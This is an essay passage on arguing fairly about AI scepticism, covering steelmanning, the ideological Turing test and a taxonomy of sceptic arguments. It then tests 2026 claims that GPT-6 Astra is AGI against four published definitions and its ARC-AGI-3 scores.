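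Improving someone's argument before judging it can also mislead. Aikin and Casey (2016), in *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, call an inappropriate improvement of an argument an "iron man". In an example from *Don't Feed The Trolls*, a television interviewer asked the Republican politician Eric Cantor how his party could oppose all tax rises when its hero Ronald Reagan had raised taxes. Cantor falsely denied that Reagan had ever done so. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that taxes were lower overall by the end of Reagan's presidency, and accused the interviewer of dishonesty. This claim was much easier to defend, but Cantor hadn't made it. By improving his argument, the blogger made an accurate question look like an attack on a straw man.

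DeBoer says believers in AI do this for their own side. In a passage quoted in *About that viral AI article*, he describes a "constant two-step" in which they make enormous claims, then call for realism when someone points out how limited the tools are. As with the complaint about critics who use "stochastic parrot" in different senses, this one is fair only if the same person makes both claims.

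Steelmanning can also make an untestable view look testable. Suppose Ben says that a machine can't really think because it has no soul. Ada generously restates this as a prediction that the model will fail at unfamiliar problems. When the model solves them, she concludes that Ben was wrong. But Ben never expected the model to fail, so the result refutes Ada's prediction and not his belief.

Ada could have avoided this by asking Ben whether he accepted her version. In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a more demanding check, the ideological Turing test. A person answers questions as though she held the opposing view, and judges try to tell her answers from those of people who really hold it. If the judges do no better than chance, she knows how people who hold the view would express it.

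Ada's steelman of scepticism, the best case she can make for it, might fail Caplan's test because no sceptic argues so carefully. She needs a convincing imitation of a typical sceptic to show that she knows what sceptics believe, but the imitation might include several bad arguments, so she needs the steelman to find out whether sceptics are right.

People often claim to have passed the Ideological Turing Test without using judges. In *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, an April 2026 episode of his podcast, Shapira debated a guest who accused Eliezer Yudkowsky of inflammatory language. According to the episode's own list of contents, Shapira "passes the Ideological Turing Test" and the two later find common ground. The guest's approval would be useful evidence that Shapira had understood him, but a verdict from judges who didn't know who was speaking would be stronger.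 Even a real pass needn't bring people closer to agreement. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project could summarise each other's best arguments quite accurately and still disagreed about the risk of catastrophe by a factor of more than 100.

### Restating scepticism as mathematics

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) tries to make sceptics' arguments precise by stating them in terms of the theory of computation, the mathematical study of what computers can do and how much time and data they need. He sorts the arguments by the kind of limit they place on "human-level language generation".

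| Kind of limit | What the sceptic claims | An argument that Guerzhoy puts here | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computability | No ordinary computer could do it, however long it ran | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems | A computer that does it |
| Complexity | A computer could do it only in an impossibly long time | Jerry Fodor's argument from the frame problem | A system that does it quickly |
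| Learnability | A network could do it, but can't learn to from a feasible amount of data | Yann LeCun's argument that models lack a picture of how the world works | A model that learns it |
| Representational capacity | This kind of network can't contain the necessary procedure | "Stochastic parrots", read as a comparison with simple word statistics | A network that contains the procedure |
| Category error | Using language isn't a computation at all | Bender and Koller's argument that form alone can't teach meaning | Nothing in the model's output |

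The claim that a language model is only word statistics can be tested once it is precise. If a model were only a table of which words usually come next, it would fail at nearly all long sums it hadn't seen. Pairs of ten-digit numbers alone make about 10^20 sums, so it can't have seen most of them.

Fodor's argument is about the frame problem, roughly the problem of working out what an action changes and what it leaves alone. The general problem is intractable, meaning the time needed to solve it grows impossibly fast. But people manage without solving it perfectly in every case, and a model might too. Guerzhoy therefore treats Fodor's argument as a claim that human-level language *may* be intractable, not that it definitely is, which would need a proof.

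In 2024, the sceptic Iris van Rooij and her colleagues offered a proof that no system like today's models could learn human-like intelligence from data in a feasible time. Guerzhoy objects that the proof shows only that *some* tasks can't be learned this way, not that human language is one of them. He could find this gap because they had written down every step. An essay that merely called human intelligence too complex to learn would have been harder to check.

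Proofs about complexity and learnability usually assume that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe this, but it is unproven. Guerzhoy points out that physical processes on Earth produced creatures with language. If that task is intractable whenever P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely accident happened. He finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in the accident. A simpler response is to doubt that the task is intractable, because evolution had to find only one way to produce speakers, and the proofs are usually about the hardest cases.

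Guerzhoy acknowledges that his method loses nuance and sees some benefit in this, because a theory with too much nuance can become impossible to refute. But the method also loses things that matter. His categories all concern producing language, and he suggests an extended Turing test as one possible standard for that. A sceptic who thinks a model could pass any such test without understanding a word will not find her view in most of these categories.

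He also finds that a surprisingly large number of the arguments are ultimately about learnability. This is partly a result of his rule for classifying them, and a different rule could give a different count. When a sceptic says that models lack some mechanism, he assumes by default that the sceptic means models can't learn it, because large enough networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms. He puts LeCun's argument under learnability for this reason.

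Guerzhoy's treatment of Noam Chomsky shows how a charitable reading can remove a claim's empirical content. In a 2023 newspaper essay, Chomsky and two colleagues wrote that ChatGPT might interpret "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk to people. Anyone can test that by asking ChatGPT. They also argued that true intelligence is capable of moral thinking, and that ChatGPT either endorses ethical and unethical decisions alike or won't commit itself to any. Guerzhoy reads this argument as a category error, because he thinks it more charitable not to attribute unproven mathematics to Chomsky. But Chomsky and his colleagues had predicted what ChatGPT would write. A model that consistently refuses to help with a fraud and firmly recommends returning a lost wallet is evidence against their prediction, whereas no answer could be evidence against the charitable version.

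### A sceptic who starts with the other side's case

Williams begins his November 2026 essay with a view he doubts, which he calls the "superintelligence perspective". Its supporters think that within a few years AI will do most of the work of improving AI, quickly producing systems far more capable than any human, which will soon transform the world. Before explaining his doubts, he gives their best evidence, including that METR's time horizon has doubled every three to four months since 2024 and that AI systems have found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software this year.

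Williams calls his position "responsible" scepticism. Responsible sceptics accept what AI can already do and don't assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could have. They can still doubt that the largest and fastest change in history will happen in the next few years, since changes like that are rare. Williams accepts that none of the reasons for doubt he knows of is decisive. He thinks they show, at most, that the believers are "directionally correct" but wrong about speed and scale.

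The concession that "AI will become more capable and change the world" rules out little except stagnation, and many people on both sides already expect it. Their predictions differ only once they say how fast and how much. The computer scientist Newport makes a much riskier claim in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, where he writes that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI". That claim would be refuted if either company created it.

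Williams's evidence about forecasters is also filtered, though probably unintentionally. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. Williams contrasts this with a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, which has held up well. But *AI 2027*, whose lead author was Kokotajlo, predicted faster progress in 2025 than actually happened, as did most of the forecasts in Taylor's review. To find out which camp forecasts better, someone would have to choose the questions before knowing the answers and score both camps on all of them.

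### Which argument to judge

DeBoer finds hardly any sceptics, while Mowshowitz sees people who underestimate AI "everywhere". Both could be right, because deBoer is mostly describing writers with large audiences and Mowshowitz is describing the public. Neither impression shows whether the sceptics' best argument is sound. To decide what is true, we should look for the strongest argument on each side, even if only one person makes it. A description of what people believe should instead report the arguments they commonly give, including bad ones. We should find those by asking a fair sample of people, because the most widely shared posts are often the silliest.

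Ada's firm might ask her whether to let the model keep the books and why the staff distrust it. To answer the first question, she should test the accountant's worry by planting errors in old ledgers and counting how many the model catches before they reach the final totals. To answer the second, she might survey all 200 employees and find that 120 distrust the model because a chatbot once got a sum wrong, while only five share the accountant's worry.

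If she writes up both results, she should label what each one is about. "The model caught 48 of 50 planted errors" addresses the accountant's argument, and the firm can use it to decide about the books. "Most of the staff are relying on an old mistake" is a finding about the staff. If she published only the second result under the headline "Doubts about AI bookkeeping are unfounded", her article would leave the accountant's argument unanswered, even if every figure in it were correct.

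## A worked case: the claim that AGI arrived in September 2026

People who say that AGI has arrived often don't say what they mean by it, so their claim is a good case for trying these methods in order. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) takes its title from his closing words to reporters, but adds that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

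The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. Huang therefore had good commercial reasons to announce AGI whether or not it existed. His claim could still be true, but his announcement is weak evidence for it.

### Which claim did they make?

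On 10 September the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concluded that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web reports that Brockman was using one of OpenAI's definitions, "generally smarter than humans". Even if he was, that definition does not include a test. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in the Australian magazine Information Age which humans the phrase refers to, what the system has to be smarter at, and which tools it may use.

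Both men had made more specific claims elsewhere. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman predicted that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". That is partly a claim about people, and a survey could test it by asking them to write down their thresholds before they see any results. Earlier in 2026 he had described himself as "70 to 80% there". According to R&D World, he expected AGI within a couple of years, as an uneven system that could still do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Many possible systems would not fit this description.

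Huang had already said in March that "we've achieved AGI". Fortune (2026) reported that he was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had defined AGI as an AI that could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. Huang added that the company needn't keep its value, and said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia. If AGI existed in March, it can't have arrived in September, so his two claims can't both be true unless he changed his definition.

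"Arrived" implies that Astra is above some threshold and that earlier systems were below it. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate matters. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. By this definition, AGI existed several years before the date Huang gives.

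### Four definitions with a threshold

At least four published definitions of AGI are specific enough to apply to Astra. One uses the ten tasks in the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who proposed that the ability to do eight of them would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and many colleagues, including Marcus, published *A Definition of AGI*. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores an AI on ten areas of ability taken from the psychology of human intelligence, such as reasoning, working memory and the storage of new long-term memories. Each area counts for 10% of the total score.

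Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) defines several levels of performance rather than a single threshold. It describes the "competent" level as closest to what many people mean by AGI. To reach that level, a system must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. "Skilled" means that a system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of adults who can write English.

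OpenAI's charter supplies the last one. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

| Definition | What would confirm that Astra meets it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Judges agree that Astra can do at least eight | It can't do three or more |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Full marks in all ten areas | A clear shortfall in any area |
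| DeepMind's "competent" level | It matches the median skilled adult on more than half of a representative list of cognitive tasks | It does so on fewer than half |
| OpenAI's charter | Working alone, it outperforms people on more than half of a fair sample of paid work | It does so on less than half |

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

Much of the argument about Astra concerned ARC-AGI-3, the latest in François Chollet's series of tests. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to learn the controls by experimenting, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve all of them. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. A system that presses buttons at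 random may finish a level, but it will use far more actions than a person.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and turns during a test. In the standard harness, used for every company's models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness, the "provider adapter", also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that Astra can keep using them.

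The 62.7% score shows how Astra compares with other models under the same minimal conditions. The 99.9% score is more useful for judging how well Astra plays with the memory features OpenAI designed for it. It is also the fairer comparison with people, who remember more than their notes from one move to the next.

ARC Prize tested Astra in both harnesses at six reasoning levels. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. This suggests that Astra can work out nearly all of the games, and that its main difficulty in the standard harness is retaining what it has worked out.

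The same results may explain a discrepancy that worried some critics. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave a score of 98.6%, but the published announcement gave 99.9%. ARC Prize lists 98.6% for the adapter at the "max" setting and 99.9% at "high". OpenAI may have replaced one setting's score with the best of the six, and the lowest was only about three points below the best.

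With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, and it acknowledged that this prediction failed. It still denies that Astra is AGI. It said when it launched the test that a full score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't raise its standard in response to Astra's success.

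Its reason is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of what people do has neither. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Learning a small game is only one kind of skill, so using the scores to measure AGI raises a problem of construct validity. The foundation also writes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness. By that criterion, Astra's 62.7% counts against the claim that AGI has arrived, and its 99.9% doesn't establish it.

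The efficiency result is also limited because ARC Prize counts actions within a game, not the experience a player brings to it. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who used the term AGI before companies adopted it, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should be able to learn from far less reading than a person does. Today's models are trained on much of the internet. If training counts towards efficiency, Astra is far less efficient than the people it beat.

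### A proof by a different model

Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which many readers connected with Astra. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The AGI Society therefore distinguishes what several systems have done together from what Astra has done.

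If the proof is correct, it shows that OpenAI has a model capable of remarkable mathematics, but not that Astra is that model. Astra's part in the work is evidence that it can formalise a difficult argument. This is close to the mathematics task in the Marcus–Brundage bet, though that task requires far more than one proof.

Results from one model can sometimes be useful evidence about another. For Turing's imitation game, the AGI Society had results only from earlier GPT models. Astra can probably do what its weaker predecessors did, so those results support a reasonable guess about Astra. A stronger model's results don't support the same guess about a weaker one.

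### Does Astra meet the definitions?

**The Marcus–Brundage tasks.** Astra hasn't been shown to meet this definition. When Astra came out, Marcus wrote in a comment, reproduced in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He has a stake in the answer, and no panel has judged Astra. But the definition requires success on at least one of the three prize-level tasks, and none of Astra's known results are of that kind.

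Failure on this list would be little evidence about whether Astra matches an ordinary person, because hardly anyone can write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery, and few people could do eight of the ten tasks. Success would be much stronger evidence that a system has general intelligence than failure would be that it lacks it.

Astra very probably falls short of the definition in *A Definition of AGI* because of its memory. Hendrycks and his colleagues gave GPT-5 a total of 57%, including zero for storing long-term memories. A system that scores zero in that area can't get more than 90% overall. Forrester, who defends the claim about Astra in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, concedes that what Astra learns in a session "dies with the run".

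Brockman told Stratechery that it makes no difference whether a system keeps its memories in its weights or writes them on a scratchpad, as long as it can learn from people and adapt to them. Hendrycks and his colleagues regard long prompts and outside storage as workarounds that can hide a missing ability. To test how well the workaround works, an office could give Astra, with its notes, and a new employee the same month of corrections, then compare how many of their old mistakes each repeats. If Astra did as well as the employee, the remaining disagreement would be about whether the definition should exclude notes.

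It's also doubtful that Astra meets the definition's requirement to recall facts without inventing them. Live Science reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra, down from 92% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own tests gave 4.2%, so the two rates clearly don't measure the same thing. The 51% rate is a large improvement, but it's hard to reconcile with full marks.

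Astra may well meet DeepMind's "competent" level, but the evidence doesn't settle the question. The AGI Society lists an Astra score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of problems hard enough to occupy professional mathematicians. Astra also scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests professional work.

These percentages can't be compared with the median skilled adult until skilled adults take the same tests. A score of 59.3% would be excellent if experienced professionals got 45%, and poor if they got 90%. ARC-AGI-3 includes a comparison with people, but ARC Prize didn't select those people for skill at puzzles. Someone also has to choose a representative list of cognitive tasks, which DeepMind's paper left to future work.

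Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of the University of New South Wales' AI institute, told Information Age he was confident that people could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such failures probably exist, but a few of them would refute only the claim that Astra matches every human ability. They would be weak evidence against its meeting a definition that requires matching only most of them.

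Astra almost certainly doesn't meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming people at most paid work. A model that acts through a computer can't lay bricks or wash a patient, so if the definition covers physical work, Astra would have to outperform people at nearly everything else. The evidence is against it even on office tasks. AutomationBench tests whether an agent can complete business procedures that span several steps and programs, and OpenAI itself reports that Astra scored 41.4%. People might also do badly on that test, but we can't assume they would.

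Astra also ranked lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, according to Live Science. This ranking only compares models, so it doesn't show how Astra performs against human workers, but it is evidence against the idea that Astra was the model that reached AGI.

The claim also fails under Brockman's earlier description of AGI as a system that can do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. A system that completes 41% of one set of computer tasks and 73% of another doesn't yet meet that description.

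Other evidence supports the claim. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that he could do everything Astra does, only more slowly. He meant this as a criticism, since he thinks Astra lacks a creative spark, but under OpenAI's definition, doing the same work faster is a way to outperform him.

A direct test would be expensive. Researchers could draw 200 pieces of paid work at random, weighting each occupation by its total wages, and have both Astra and experienced workers do each one. Customers would then choose the better result without knowing which was which. If Astra won on 130 of the 200, luck would be a very unlikely explanation, because a system that won half the time on average would do that well in fewer than one in 10,000 repeats of the test.

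Whether a system counts as AGI depends partly on the wage weights. Johnson objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If nurses' pay doubled, a system could stop counting as AGI without changing. Fixing the weights before the test would prevent that, but would leave open her deeper question of why we should define intelligence by pay.

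Markets provide a more indirect sign. If investors came to believe that AI would soon make everyone much richer, they would have less reason to save, and real interest rates should rise. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) adds in its headline that "the market doesn't care". This reported indifference is weak evidence about Astra, since investors may have already expected such a model or may think companies will take years to use it.

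Newer models don't change these four verdicts. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and one of its researchers, Noam Brown, said that it surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains", which is a much narrower claim than Brockman's. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Because his complaint is about GPT-6.2, it doesn't count against GPT-6, just as the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't count in GPT-6's favour.

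### The defenders' best case and Marcus's reply

Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question by corporate decree. This is a fair criticism of Huang, but it doesn't apply to defenders of the claim who define AGI.

The research firm Forrester says it published a definition of AGI in August 2025, more than a year before Astra. It defined AGI as software that can pursue goals on its own in different domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building software tools. It predicted four stages and expected the lowest, "competent AGI", between 2026 and 2030. Forrester now thinks Astra has barely reached that stage. Its analysts accuse others of raising the standard for AGI towards superintelligence, and they have a point, because a system doesn't need to win prizes to be as intelligent as most people.

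Publishing the criteria in advance makes this a much better case than Huang's, but the criteria themselves are weak. Competent AGI, the lowest stage, only has to work within a specific domain and under close supervision, although Forrester's general definition requires software that acts on its own in many domains. This stage therefore drops most of what the words "general" and "autonomously" added. Someone can agree that Astra meets it and still deny that Astra meets any of the other four definitions.

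The evidence also comes from different harnesses. Alongside the 62.7%, Forrester cites software libraries that Astra wrote during a game as proof that it builds tools. ARC Prize saw Astra write those libraries in a third harness, which let it run code. The strongest evidence that Astra learns within a session comes from the provider adapter. Astra may still have all these abilities even if it needs a different harness to show each one, but the demonstration would be stronger if it showed them together.

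Forrester also accuses Marcus of inconsistency, because Marcus helped to write *A Definition of AGI* and then cited the ten tasks against Huang. Marcus didn't invent a new requirement, since the tasks are older than the definition. But he now has two standards, and a model could one day get full marks on the 2025 definition without writing a prize-worthy screenplay. He could remove the suspicion of inconsistency by saying now what he would conclude if that happened.

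### An earlier claim and Edward Feser's objection

Early in 2026, several academics argued that AI already had human-level intelligence, citing "a cascade of evidence" from what language models could do. At about the same time, the investment firm Sequoia announced AGI, which it defined as "the ability to figure things out". Sequoia admitted that its agents still failed and sometimes took the wrong approach. But it didn't say which things an agent must figure out, or how often, so any success fits its definition regardless of the failures.

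*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that people who make such claims confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. If so, models with excellent scores should do much worse on messy, unfamiliar work. Astra's scores of 99.9% on closed games and 41.4% on business procedures fit this prediction, although the tests differ in too many ways for the gap alone to prove it.

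The philosopher Edward Feser, quoted in the blog post *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, objects on different grounds. He complains that the academics gave no serious definition of intelligence and so couldn't say how to detect it. He also argues that their evidence amounts to an appeal to the Turing test, which can't distinguish real intelligence from a clever imitation. He separates the question of what would lead people to judge a machine intelligent from the question of what would make it intelligent.

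Feser's complaint about definitions is reasonable, and the four definitions above are one way to answer it. His argument about imitation, like Searle's Chinese room, gives no reason to expect that Astra will fail at any of Marcus's tasks or at most paid work. A person can therefore accept his argument and still believe that Astra meets, or will soon meet, one of the definitions, while denying that meeting it is enough for intelligence.

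The blog post also argues from statistics that coping with something new isn't enough for intelligence. A line fitted to points on a graph gives an answer for a value that nobody has measured, and nobody thinks the line is intelligent. That is true of the line, but its answer is good only if the new point follows the old pattern, and ARC Prize designed its games so that players would have to discover each pattern for themselves. The comparison would be more persuasive if the post listed new situations that a mere model can't handle.

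The writer wants a practical test of AGI that both AI's promoters and critics like Feser would agree to. Promoters might accept one, but Feser would first have to give up part of his argument, because he could say of any task that a clever imitation had done it.
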